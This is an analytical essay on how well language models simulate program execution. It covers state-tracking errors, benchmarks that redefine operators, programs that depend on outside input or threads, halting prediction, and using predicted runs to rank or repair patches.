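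Errors usually began when the model wrote a line that did not come next in the program. Rahmani gives an example with three variables that start at 6, 6 and 8. The program first runs `a, b, c = b, c, a`, which moves every value one place to the left, and the model correctly gave 6, 8 and 6. The next line, `a, b, c = b, a, c`, swaps the first two values and should give 8, 6 and 6. The model instead wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b` and continued with 6, 6 and 8, which is the correct result for the line it had invented.

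Rahmani then used teacher forcing, supplying the correct next line at every step and leaving the model to give the new values. Accuracy was now about 90% even for 128 lines. Rahmani concludes that the model can track state reliably over long runs, and that the failures come from "action hallucination", in which the model invents lines.

This conclusion depends on treating the next line as separate from the state. But the code and the current state determine which line comes next, so writing the wrong line is as much a state-tracking error as writing 12 instead of 11. Because these programs have no loops or branches, the next line is always the one directly below. The model failed at this simplest form of the task, and teacher forcing supplied the correct line for it.

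In programs with branches, supplying the next line would reveal even more. If that line is inside an `if x > 10:` block, it shows that x is greater than 10, so the model doesn't have to work that out. A good score with teacher forcing is therefore evidence only that the model can apply a given line to given values, which is one part of simulating a program.

The paper and Rahmani's blog post describe the experiment differently, and the estimate of that component's accuracy depends on which description is right. The paper describes supplying only the correct lines. In the blog post, Rahmani writes that the model also received the correct intermediate state after each line, which stops errors from carrying over. If the model had to use its own values for all 128 lines, 90% accuracy implies only about one error in 1,200 updates. If it received the correct values each time and Rahmani scored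 only the last update, 90% is the accuracy of a single update, and a model with that accuracy would have almost no chance of getting through 128 updates unaided.

The trace format may explain why the model loses its place. Frames quote the text of each line but don't number it, so the model has to find the current line in the program and copy the one after it. Each line rearranges five variables, which allows only 120 different lines. If the lines are random, a program with 8 of them will usually have no repeated lines, whereas one with 128 will contain about 68 matching pairs on average. A repeated line has several possible successors, and the model must look further back in the trace to choose the right one. The transformers that Li, Svete and colleagues designed to simulate a computer avoid this problem by writing a program counter into their log. Adding line numbers to the traces would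 show whether that also works here.

Ordinary programs have fewer lines that look alike, and their mix of errors is different. On CRUXEval, *CWM* reports that 96.9% of the variable snapshots and 96.5% of the lines in the model's traces were exactly right. On a set of functions like those in the model's training data, lines were exactly right more often than snapshots (98.0% against 96.4%). We can't tell from these figures which kind of error came first, because a wrong value may lead to a wrong branch, and a wrong line may lead to wrong values.

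*Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (Beck, Gehring and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by testing one prediction at a time after a correct history. The models predicted the next line reliably, and most of the remaining errors were in the values of variables and in what functions returned. This is nearly the reverse of Rahmani's finding. The main difficulty seems to shift from predicting values within a single step of ordinary code to keeping track of the place in the program during long runs of similar lines.

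### Skipping steps and rewarding answers

Beck and colleagues also addressed the length of traces. People who use a debugger seldom step through every line. They run to a chosen line, or to the end of the current function, and then look at the variables. The researchers turned Meta's traces into such sessions, with randomly chosen debugger commands, and trained the Code World Model on 50 billion tokens of them. The action in s' = T(s, a) is now a command such as "run until this function returns", and the model has to give the resulting state without writing the intermediate ones.

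On CRUXEval, the original model predicted 58.1% of outputs correctly when it jumped straight to the return frame, and 77.9% after the new training. Accuracy rose to 83.2% when the command included the return line, though for a function with several return statements this also reveals which one the program reaches. Generating the full trace had given 87.7%, so a single jump now comes fairly close at a fraction of the length. Accuracy still fell as the jump skipped a larger share of the run, and it fell faster for a model with 1.8 billion parameters.

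The plain-language traces of Maimon and colleagues can also save tokens, since an explanation can summarise a long loop in one sentence. However, the check on the training data is weaker. The researchers discarded explanations that ended in the wrong output, but an explanation with a mistake in the middle and the right output at the end could remain in the data.

They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on contest programs, which are harder than CRUXEval's functions. A model earned +1 for predicting exactly what a program would print and −1 otherwise, regardless of how it reached the answer. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly predicted 79.7% of outputs for programs that solve LiveCodeBench problems, while an otherwise identical model trained without the explained traces reached 75.7%. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the scores were 66.4%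 with the traces and 57.1% without. The traces therefore still helped, especially the smaller model, but models rewarded for correct outputs reached most of the same accuracy without them.

The Code World Model improved in the same way. Meta's released version correctly predicted the outputs of 57.7% and 68.6% of model-written solutions to problems from two contest collections. After reinforcement learning on output prediction alone, it predicted 85.0% and 88.6%. But the released version had already found the right output for 80.4% and 87.9% in at least one of five attempts. Much of the improvement therefore came from consistently giving answers that the model could previously reach only some of the time.

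## Do models apply the rules they are given or the languages they remember?

A model trained on Python traces learns the transition function of a single language. It may predict Python programs accurately and still fail on a language with different rules, even when the prompt states those rules. Tests on familiar languages can't reveal this, because a model that remembers how Python works gives the same answers as one that applies the stated rules. To distinguish between these models, researchers keep the symbols of a familiar language, change their meanings, and state the new meanings in the prompt.

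Suppose `+` now means subtraction and `-` means addition:

```c
x = 8;
y = (x + 3);
z = (y - 1);
```

Under the ordinary rules, y is 11 and z is 10, while under the new rules, y is 5 and z is 6. A model that applies the new rules on only one of the two lines gets 4 or 12 for z, so each way of reading the program gives a different value of z.

Jin and Rinard also changed the meanings of operations, but only to check their probes, and they never gave their model the new rules. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) was an early test that did state the rules. It described ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that list and string indices start at 1, so `"code"[1]` is "c" instead of "o".

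### What the models receive

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PLSemanticsBench*, asked whether a model can act as an interpreter using only a language's formal semantics. The 2026 version of their paper, *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, reports results for 11 models. The programs are in C*, a small language similar to C, with whole-number variables, conditions and loops. Besides the program, the prompt contains the language's grammar and a complete list of inference rules. This is the rule for addition:

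```
    v3 = v1 + v2
--------------------
⟨v1 + v2, σ, χ⟩ → v3
```

The condition is above the line and the conclusion is below it. The `+` below the line is a symbol in the program, and the one above is ordinary addition. When both sides of a `+` are already numbers, the expression becomes their sum. σ holds the values of the variables, and χ records the loops in progress. Redefining `+` as subtraction changes the condition to v3 = v1 − v2.

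The researchers wrote the rules in two styles. The small-step version has 78 rules, each covering one tiny step, and the K version has 36 coarser ones. They also altered the language in two ways:

- **Swapped operators:** `+` trades meanings with `-`, `*` with `/`, `<` with `>`, `==` with `!=`, and "and" with "or".
- **New symbols:** letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords, with the ordinary meanings.

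A model has to look up the rules in both cases, but only the swapped operators have a familiar meaning that can interfere.

The benchmark contains 162 programs adapted by hand from coding exercises (median length 19 lines), 165 contest solutions translated by a language model (106 lines), and 165 programs produced by a random program generator (794 lines). The translated and randomly generated programs run for about the same number of steps (medians of 180 and 190), although the randomly generated ones are far longer.

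### Swapped operators and new symbols

The table gives the percentage of programs for which a model predicted the final value of every variable, using the small-step rules:

| Programs | Model | No rules given | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Llama-3.3 70B, step by step | 75 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| Human-written | DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
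| Human-written | QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| Human-written | o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| Human-written | GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Human-written | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Translated | GPT-5-mini | 94 | 95 | 65 | 90 |
| Translated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 94 | 87 | 93 |
| Machine-generated | GPT-5-mini | 57 | 55 | 17 | 23 |
| Machine-generated | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 69 | 39 | 47 |

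The first three models nearly always failed when operators were swapped, but they did far better with symbols they had hardly ever seen. The familiar meanings of the operators must have interfered, because the new symbols should have been at least as hard if looking up rules were the only difficulty.

Written-out reasoning raised Llama's score under the ordinary rules from 25% to 77%, but its score with swapped operators fell from 5% to 2%. Llama was probably applying the ordinary rules more carefully even when the operators were swapped. Accuracy scores can't confirm this, but counting how many wrong answers match the ordinary reading would test it directly.

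The gap is much smaller in the stronger reasoning models. On human-written programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost one point with swapped operators. On machine-generated programs it lost 30, but it also lost 22 with new symbols, so most of that loss seems to come from the difficulty of tracking any unfamiliar notation over hundreds of lines. Familiar meanings interfered more under the K rules, where it lost 43 points with swapped operators and 20 with new symbols. The scoring also makes the losses look larger, because one wrong variable fails a whole program. Under the small-step rules with swapped operators, Gemini still got an average of 71% of the variables right in machine-generated programs, compared with 95% under the ordinary rules.

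### Other reasons for the drop

To check whether the models had misread the notation, the researchers asked them to match single rules to plain-language descriptions, with five choices each time. Most scored close to 100%, including on the altered rules. But recognising one rule is much easier than finding the right one among 78 for every operation in a program.

Long lists of rules lower some models' scores. Qwen2.5 32B, answering without written-out reasoning, fell from 50% to 33% on human-written programs when the prompt included the ordinary rules, which it could have ignored. Most of the reasoning models gained a few points or stayed level with these rules, so the length of the prompt can't explain why they did worse when operators were swapped.

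The style of the rules affected the scores. With swapped operators, QwQ 32B scored 7% under the small-step rules and 71% under the K rules, although both give every operator the same meaning. A model that could never set aside the usual meaning of `+` should have failed with both. One possible reason for the gap is that the K rules write real addition as `+Int`, which is hard to confuse with the program's own `+`, whereas the small-step rules use the same sign for both. But o3-mini did better with the small-step rules (63% against 41%), so notation can't fully explain the effect of style.

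Tokenization is another possible cause, since the Caucasian Albanian letters roughly double the number of tokens in a program. When the researchers used replacement symbols that each take a single token, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy stayed about the same or fell slightly. But they tested this only on human-written programs, and the extra tokens should matter most in the longest programs.

An altered task can also add an unrelated difficulty. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that this happens in letter puzzles that use a shuffled alphabet. It attributes the models' failures to trouble counting positions in the new alphabet, and concludes that these failures don't show a general inability to solve analogies. Swapping `+` and `-` adds no such counting, so it is a cleaner test than a shuffled alphabet or ThonPy.

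People would presumably also make mistakes if `+` meant minus. Neither this benchmark nor the later study based on it includes human scores, so we can't say how large a drop is normal for people. Still, occasional slips would hardly lower someone's score from 95% to 3% on short programs.

When the models had to list every rule applied and every intermediate state, only four got any human-written program completely right. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 32% under the ordinary small-step rules and 35% with swapped operators. The swap didn't lower its score, so remembered meanings don't explain why long traces are so hard.

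### Will the program run or halt on an error?

Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues asked models for a much shorter answer in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (October 2026). The model must predict whether a program finishes or halts on an error and, if it halts, give the number of the rule behind the error. The researchers took 491 working programs from the earlier benchmark and made five broken versions of each. The errors were a `break` outside any loop, a `continue` outside any loop, a division by zero, a remainder operation with a zero divisor, and the use of an undeclared variable. Random guessing would be right about one time in six.

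They tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. These are the percentages of right answers for the three strongest, using the small-step rules:

| Model | Human-written: ordinary | Swapped | New symbols | Machine-generated: ordinary | Swapped | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 98 | 71 | 88 | 90 | 57 | 57 |
| Ministral 3 14B, step by step | 99 | 78 | 89 | 76 | 51 | 52 |
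| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, step by step | 97 | 78 | 68 | 77 | 44 | 29 |

The scores above 70% with swapped operators overstate how well the models apply the new meanings. When `*` means division, a division by zero looks like `3045 * 0`, and a model that reads this as multiplication misses the error. The swap doesn't change the symbols involved in the other four errors, so a model that ignored the new meanings could still be right on five sixths, or 83%, of the short programs. None of the models scored above 81% on human-written programs with swapped operators.

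Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap, and that the most common error for DeepSeek-Qwen 32B and Qwen2.5-Coder 32B was accepting a broken program as valid. Both findings are consistent with the models reading `*` with its usual meaning. But only a sixth of the cases test this directly, so the study is better evidence about division than about rules in general.

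Here, new symbols lowered the models' scores more than swapped operators did (a median loss of 32 points on human-written programs, against 19), which reverses the earlier result. This is probably because the new symbols also replace `break` and `continue`, so they disguise more of the errors. The scoring is also strict. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B once correctly identified a remainder on division by zero but was marked wrong for citing Rule 24 instead of Rule 23. Such mix-ups were a minority of the errors on human-written programs and much more common on machine-generated ones.

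### Newer models and rarer languages

Neither study tested a leading model from 2026. *When Models Ignore Definitions* (Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on 30 short questions about logic and circuits. On the questions that redefined an operator or a gate, Claude Haiku 4.5 and ChatGPT-5.2 Pro each answered 86% correctly, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% correctly. These percentages match six, six and five correct answers out of seven, so one answer changes a score by about 14 points.

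In Boolean algebra, AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". One question redefined AB as A + B and asked for a simpler form of AB + A′B. Under that definition, the expression becomes A + B + A′ + B, which is always true. ChatGPT and Gemini answered B, which is correct under the usual definition. Claude's error, on a question about a NAND gate, is more debatable. The question said the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, which is how an AND gate behaves, but Claude used the standard NAND table. The description may well have been a mistake, and a helpful assistant might reasonably point it out.

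In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) asked five models to write programs in five rare programming languages, including Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The prompt included each language's documentation. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python but at most 11% in any of the rare languages. However, the inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, and writing a program is a different task from predicting what one does.

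The result was very different when models had tools. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, let coding agents run their programs in four of the five languages. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Metaprogramming Reflex* that GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems on average. In Brainfuck and one other language, the strongest agents often wrote Python code that generated the program. They used a familiar language to write in an unfamiliar one, and they could run each attempt instead of predicting its output.

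*Code over Words* (2026) proposes a similar indirect approach for systems whose rules change. A model learns to turn the stated rules into a Python function that computes the next state, and a planning program then runs this function to choose actions. The training examples come in pairs that show the same grid under contradictory rules, so the model can't get both right from the grid alone.

### One language or any language?

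A world model of Python needs only one transition function, the T in s' = T(s, a), which it can learn in training. A model that handled closed formal systems in general would have to take T as part of its input and apply the rules it was given. Most of the models in these tests were good at predicting short programs under ordinary rules but bad at following swapped rules, so their success on C-like programs is no evidence that they could handle an arbitrary formal system.

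Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that a language model can follow a new T on short programs. On long machine-generated programs, it was right less than half the time under either alteration, but it also got about 30% of them wrong under the ordinary rules. It therefore applies new rules less reliably than familiar ones, and the difference grows with the size of the program.

The distinction matters even to someone who only uses Python, because Python lets programmers define what `+` does for a new type of object. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* gives the example of a class `X` whose `+` subtracts, so that `X(10) + X(3)` holds the value 7. How well a model does on ordinary Python is a poor guide to how well it will do on such code, or on a company's in-house language. A better guide would be its results on programs where reading the symbols in their usual sense gives the wrong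 answer.

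## When does a program stop being a closed system?

Even a model that applies every rule of Python correctly can't reliably predict what this program prints:

```python
import time
x = 3
if time.time() % 2 < 1:
    x = x*2
print(x)
```

The function `time.time()` returns the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The condition is true during every other second, so the program prints 6 about half the time and 3 otherwise. A predictor that knows the code but not the time can't do better than chance, so its wrong answers aren't evidence of bad reasoning.

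This program breaks the condition that nothing outside the description affects a closed system. Ordinary software often breaks the other conditions too, and what the predictor lacks differs from case to case.

### Input from outside

When a program takes input e from outside, its transition function becomes s' = T(s, a, e). The code and the current state still determine which statement comes next, but not what e will be:

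```python
rate = float(open("rate.txt").read())
price = requests.get(url).json()["price"]
print(price * rate)
```

Here the predictor lacks the contents of a file and a server's reply. The file is easy to include in the prompt, and if it contains 1.2, the first line is then as predictable as `rate = 1.2`. The server's reply is harder to supply, because it may depend on the time, on other customers and on code that only the server's owner can read.

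Whether a program is a closed system depends on how much its description includes. If an engineer records the files a program reads, the replies it receives and the clock times it uses during one run, anyone can replay that run exactly, and the replay is a closed system. A description in words usually leaves out more than such a recording does. *From Word to World* (2025), a study of language models as simulators of text-based environments, treats those environments as partially observable because their true state contains more than the text describes.

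### Rules that are out of view

A program can also depend on code that the predictor hasn't seen:

```python
from pricing import discount
print(discount(100))
```

The name `discount` suggests a result below 100, but the predictor doesn't have the function's body and has to guess. A model may have memorized a popular library's source from its training data, but the prediction still depends on which version the program uses. The version of the language matters too. `round(2.5)` gives 3.0 in Python 2 and 2 in Python 3, which rounds halves to the nearest even number.

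Missing source code doesn't explain every failure on libraries, however. In the October benchmark of real programs, almost none of the models could predict the NetworkX routine, even though Chen and colleagues gave them both its source and its input.

### More than one possible next state

In a closed system, the same state and action always lead to the same next state. Threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, can break this condition:

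```python
from threading import Thread
x = 3
def double():
    global x
    x = x*2
def add_one():
    global x
    x = x + 1
threads = [Thread(target=double), Thread(target=add_one)]
for t in threads: t.start()
for t in threads: t.join()
print(x)
```

If the doubling happens first, the result is 7, and if the addition happens first, it is 8. If both threads read the 3 before either stores its result, x ends as 6 or 4, depending on which thread stores last. The predictor lacks the schedule, which is the order in which the computer runs the two threads' steps. In practice the program nearly always prints 7, because the first thread usually finishes before the second starts, so a model that answers 7 will do well on a test based on one run even if it doesn't account for the other possible results.

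A fairer question is which results are possible. The code contains everything needed to work out the answer (4, 6, 7 and 8), so a wrong answer to this question does count against the predictor's reasoning.

Competitions for software verification tools ask questions of this kind. Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 2,328 C programs from one such competition in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*. In these programs, a special function stands for an unknown input, and the question is whether the program stops for every possible value of that input. GPT-5 failed on 15% of the multi-threaded programs, mostly by predicting that a program could run forever when it always stops. It made almost no errors on simple loops, arrays and recursion. The researchers don't claim that the threads caused the errors, since programs in different categories also differ in other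 ways.

A single thread can have an unpredictable order too:

```python
print(list({"ant", "bee", "cat"}))
```

Python arranges strings in a set partly according to a random number that it normally picks at startup, so the order can change from run to run. The predictor doesn't have that number. If the programmer writes `sorted` instead of `list`, the output no longer depends on the number.

In C, the rules sometimes give no next state at all:

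```c
int bigger(int x) { return x + 1 > x; }
```

This function returns 1 for almost every x. But if x is the largest number an `int` can hold, usually 2,147,483,647, the addition overflows. The C standard calls this undefined behaviour and places no requirements on what the program does. A compiler may assume that overflow never happens and make the function always return 1. It may also produce an ordinary machine addition, which wraps round to a large negative number, so that the function returns 0. Knowing the C standard is therefore not enough to predict the result, which also depends on the compiler, its version and its settings.

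### How tests and traces leave the open parts out

Most of the accuracy figures for program prediction come from closed programs, because researchers remove the others. Chen and colleagues started with 350 hard contest problems, kept programs for 320 of them, and then dropped two because their output varied between runs, which left no single right answer to mark. They had to drop only two because contest programs are unusually self-contained. A typical one reads its input, computes and prints an answer without using a network or a clock. The benchmark also leaves out some recursive programs and some with very large states, so it doesn't cover all closed programs.

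The training data for Meta's Code World Model has a similar gap, because its traces omit global variables and outside effects. This can make a deterministic program look random:

```python
count = 0
def visit():
    global count
    count += 1
    return count
```

The first call to `visit` returns 1 and the second returns 2, but the recorded states before the two `return` lines are identical because the function has no local variables. To predict the results, a model has to work out `count` from the code and the earlier calls. It may not have those calls, because Meta's researchers cut some of their single-function traces out of longer test runs, according to *CWM*.

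### Closed systems can still be hard to predict

Supplying all the missing information makes a program closed, but not necessarily easy to predict. This loop halves even numbers, and triples odd ones and adds 1:

```python
steps = 0
while n != 1:
    n = n//2 if n % 2 == 0 else 3*n + 1
    steps += 1
```

The Collatz loop halves a number if it is even and replaces it with 3n + 1 if it is odd, repeating until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, this takes 10 steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. Nothing outside the loop affects it and the rules fit on one line, but there is no obvious way to work out that 27 takes 111 steps without following them.

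Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no shortcut can work for every program. Suppose somebody had written a function `halts(p, x)` that always gave the right answer to whether program p stops on input x. We could then write:

```python
def contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        while True:
            pass
```

Suppose `contrary` runs on its own code. If `halts` returns True, meaning that this run stops, the run loops forever. If `halts` returns False, the run stops at once. Either answer is wrong, so no such function can exist. Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result to every non-trivial property of what programs do, such as whether two programs always give the same results.

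The proof rules out a method that is right about every program, but not good predictions about the programs people usually write. For example, `while x % 2 == 0: x = x + 2` runs forever if x starts out even. We could never confirm this by watching the loop run, but it follows from the fact that adding 2 to an even number gives another even number.

The proof also assumes unlimited memory and programs of any length. A real computer has finitely many states, so a closed program that never stops must eventually repeat one of them. In principle we could wait for the repetition, but even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

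Meta's researchers expected language models to have trouble determining whether a program stops, because no method can do this for every program. They tested this with 230 Python programs translated from C, half of which always stop. To claim that a program could run forever, a model had to name an input that would make it run forever. The claim counted as correct if the program was known to have such an input and was still running on the named input after five seconds.

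| Model | Immediate answer | Prompted to work step by step | Trained reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 37% | 55% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49% | 68% | 94% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43% | 48% | not available |

Answering "always stops" every time would score 50%. The immediate answers score lower, partly because detecting an endless loop counts only if the model also outputs a suitable input.

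An accuracy of 94% would be less useful on ordinary software, where hundreds or thousands of loops stop for every one that doesn't. If one loop in a thousand ran forever, and a model was right 94% of the time about both kinds, it would raise more than 60 false alarms for each endless loop it found.

Sultan and colleagues tested models on longer programs, using the verification competition's scoring system. Correctly predicting that a program always stops earns two points. Correctly predicting that it could run forever earns one point, but only if the model also gives a valid description of an endless run. Wrongly predicting that a program always stops loses 32 points, and wrongly predicting that it could run forever loses 16. A model can also abstain. The researchers asked each model ten times and counted its answer only if all ten agreed. GPT-5 scored 3,520 out of a possible 4,079, and Claude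 Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Only PROTON, the competition's best verification tool, scored higher, with 3,685. The models and the tools ran on different hardware with different limits, so the ranking is approximate.

GPT-5 was much worse at proving its answers. When it correctly predicted that a program could run forever, its description of the endless run passed an automatic check only 41% of the time. The competition accepts a description if any of several checkers approves it, and Sultan and colleagues used only one, so 41% may be somewhat too low. GPT-5 was usually right about these programs even though no general method exists, and its more practical weakness was that it often couldn't give a proof others could check.

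### Simulating games, terminals and desktops

Some researchers have asked models to simulate systems that are less closed, or that are available to the model only through a description. In *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the state of a text game and a player's action, and asked for the next state. In one game, the player's action turns on a tap, and the environment then fills a cup in the sink with water.

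At best, GPT-4 correctly predicted 77.1% of the changes caused directly by actions and 49.7% of those caused by the environment. When it had to predict both in one step, it got at most 59.9% of transitions right. At that rate, fewer than 1% of ten-step simulations would be entirely correct. The errors were mostly in properties that required arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature.

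The games were ordinary programs, but GPT-4 received their rules in words instead of code. Details missing from the written rules could explain some of its errors, though probably not most. Four of the researchers tried the task with the same kind of written rules, on a sample from the five games that GPT-4 found hardest. They averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4.

GPT-4 is now far out of date, but some newer models also do poorly on such tasks. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models predict changes in small simulated worlds. The score (F1) combines the share of predicted changes that were right with the share of real changes that the model predicted, and 1 is perfect. Three "Flash" models, from GLM, Qwen and DeepSeek, scored between 0.32 and 0.40 when they had to predict a world's own development without feedback, and between 0.41 and 0.52 when they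 could act and see the results after each prediction. These averages combine runs with explicit rules and runs with only vague descriptions, so they don't show how much of the shortfall came from missing information.

The result of a terminal command can depend on information that isn't in the command. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models to predict how terminals, websites, phones and other computer environments respond to an agent's actions. The prompt can describe the starting state, including the installed packages and free disk space. In one example, the machine has only 2 GB free, so installing a large software package fails after the download has finished. The same command would succeed with more free space, so a model couldn't reliably predict the result without that information.

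The team also adjusted its scoring so that models wouldn't lose marks for details nobody could reproduce, such as timestamps and process numbers. Factual accuracy improved more than any other aspect of the simulation during the last stage of training, but it still had the lowest score. Some of the factual errors were probably unavoidable, since a model can't infer what an unfamiliar file contains from the command that opens it.

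Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Computers*, went further and tried to replace the running computer with a neural network, using video models instead of language models. One network received a description of a terminal session and the first image of the screen, and generated the images that followed. Another did the same for a desktop, using recorded mouse and keyboard actions. Neither had access to the real computer's internal state.

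The networks learned much of what a computer screen looks like. The terminal model produced readable text at normal font sizes and could keep a short session coherent. After training on clean, scripted sessions, it got 54% of characters and 31% of whole lines right, up from 3% and 1% before training. The desktop model placed the cursor correctly 98.7% of the time when given both the cursor's coordinates and pictures of it at each recorded position, but only 8.7% when given the coordinates alone. The high score therefore mainly reflects the model's ability to draw the cursor where the pictures showed it.

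The terminal model was much worse at computing, answering only 4% of 100 basic arithmetic problems correctly. More detailed prompts raised this to 83%, but such prompts can contain the answer or strong hints, so Zhuge and colleagues credit the gain to the model's ability to display what it is given. They also found that the networks could not yet reliably reuse what they had learned or stay stable over long runs. All the tests replayed recorded actions, so they don't show how the networks would perform with a user who reacts to what is on the screen.

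The line `print(17*23)` in a terminal contains everything needed to predict the output, 391, so missing information can't explain the arithmetic failures. Predicting the output of `ls`, which lists the files in a folder, requires information about what is on the disk. If a test mixes both kinds of command and reports a single score, readers can't tell whether a model needs better reasoning or a fuller description of the system.

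### Hidden information about people

Some of the information that matters in software work isn't on any computer. Suppose a client asks for a list of names in alphabetical order, and a programmer writes:

```python
sorted(["adam", "Zoe"])
```

Python sorts uppercase letters before lowercase ones, so sorting the names "adam" and "Zoe" gives `['Zoe', 'adam']`. A model can predict this output with certainty and still be unable to predict whether the client will accept it.

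Maloo compares a software engineer's job to poker because of this kind of hidden information, even though writing code resembles chess. The hidden information also includes what reviewers prefer, how an organisation's politics will affect a design, and what users will need later. Maloo distinguishes hidden information from difficulty. Proving a theorem is hard but closed, while negotiating a salary is easier but depends on what the other side knows and wants. Better reasoning doesn't give a model the hidden information, and text is a poor source of it because people write down their decisions more often than the alternatives they considered.

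Maloo's description of code is too simple in two ways. It treats programs as having no hidden state that matters, which is true of the doubling loop but not of a program that reads a clock or calls a server. It also assumes that nobody is working against the programmer, but attackers look for inputs the programmer didn't expect.

One reply to the argument about hidden information is that an agent can go and get the information. It can open `rate.txt`, check which version of a library is installed, or ask the client how to treat capital letters. Maloo's remedy also relies on action. Developers would put models in environments where other agents respond, and train them on the results of their actions instead of on whether their text looks reasonable. But those results may take a long time to appear. For example, nobody may know whether an email helped until the negotiation is over.

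How well the reply works depends on what information is missing. Reading a file shows what it contained at that moment. Running the two-thread program once shows only one of its four possible results, and compiling the overflow example shows only what one compiler does with it. A client can answer a question about capital letters but may not know what the company will need next year. A human engineer would have the same problem.

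## When is a predicted run good enough, and when should the program be run?

Running a short program is better than predicting its result, because a computer runs a ten-line Python function correctly in a fraction of a second, while a language model takes longer and is sometimes wrong. A predicted run is worth considering when a real one is slow, when the software the program needs is hard to install, or when running the program could do damage, such as deleting customers' data.

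### Ranking ten patches

Suppose an agent has written ten candidate patches for a bug. Running the project's tests on one patch takes 30 minutes, while a model can predict the result in one minute. Each patch has a 20% chance of working, and the model predicts correctly 80% of the time for both working and broken patches.

This predictor is less useful than its accuracy suggests. Out of 100 such patches, 20 work, and the model approves 16 of them. The other 80 are broken, but the model approves 16 of those too. If the approved patches were released without testing, half of them would be broken.

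Real tests of the highest-ranked patches improve the odds. In this table, the agent stops as soon as a patch passes:

| Strategy | Chance of finding a working patch | Average real runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict all ten, accept the top one untested | 49% | 0 | 10 minutes |
| Test two at random | 36% | 1.8 | 54 minutes |
| Predict all ten, test the top two | 71% | 1.5 | 55 minutes |
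| Predict all ten, test in ranked order | 89% | 2.8 | 94 minutes |
| Test in random order | 89% | 4.5 | 134 minutes |

Testing the two top-ranked patches takes about as long as testing two at random and is twice as likely to find one that works. If the agent keeps going down the ranked list, the model's errors can delay finding a working patch but never make it miss one. Continuing takes 39 minutes longer on average than stopping after two and raises the chance of success by 18 percentage points, so it makes sense if a working patch is worth more than about three and a half hours of testing time.

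Ranking requires ten predictions and saves an average of 1.7 real runs, so it is worthwhile only if a prediction takes less than about a sixth as long as a real run. If the tests finish in a second, the agent should just run them.

The calculation assumes that the tests always reveal whether a patch works, that each patch's chance of working is independent of the others, and that the model's errors are independent too. The last assumption is the least realistic, because patches for the same bug share most of their code, and a model that misreads a shared line may be wrong about all of them. In the extreme case, the model is right about all ten patches 80% of the time and wrong about all ten otherwise. Testing the top two then still succeeds 71% of the time, but testing a third adds almost nothing, whereas with independent errors it would raise the chance to 81%.

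### A model that checks its own programs

Shared errors are a particular risk when one model both writes a program and predicts its run. If the model misunderstands a Python method, it may write a bug, and the same misunderstanding may make it miss the bug when it predicts the run. Maimon and colleagues (April 2026) tested this arrangement on contest problems. Each problem comes with a few public tests, each giving an input and the correct output. A solution counts as correct if it passes hidden tests.

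Meta's Code World Model and a smaller Qwen model were trained both to solve programming problems and to predict what programs print. Each model then wrote several programs for a problem, predicted their outputs on the public tests, and submitted the program that passed the most tests according to those predictions. The paper's results section reports that this raised the share of correct submissions by 2 to 8 percentage points, but its introduction gives the largest gain as 5.5.

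The Code World Model also used predictions to repair its programs:

1. It writes a solution.
2. In a separate session, it predicts the solution's output on each public test, without seeing the correct output.
3. It compares the predicted and correct outputs, then either submits the solution or writes a new one and returns to step 2.

In one problem, a backspace key does nothing when there is no text to delete. The model's first program left out that case. The model predicted that the program would print NO for all four examples, although two should have been YES. It then found the missing case and corrected the program.

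The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two contest collections:

| Method | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to solve problems, no feedback | 60.8% | 61.0% |
| Repair with predicted runs | 63.2% | 62.3% |
| Repair with real runs | 65.3% | 63.8% |

Predicted runs gave about half the improvement that real runs did. The comparison with the first row is loose because the model in that row was trained differently. On CodeContests, only 57.8% of the repairing model's first attempts were right. Its repairs then fixed 10.4% of all solutions and broke 5.0%.

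The extra training was essential. Maimon and colleagues found that without it, the same repair procedure lowered the original Code World Model's score on CodeContests from 49.0% to 44.2% and Qwen3-32B's from 44.7% to 34.1%. These models often predicted the wrong output and failed to use the feedback.

Contest programs usually run in seconds, so anyone solving these problems in practice should run the tests. The experiment is more useful for estimating how much is lost by predicting results when real runs would take a lot of time or computing power.

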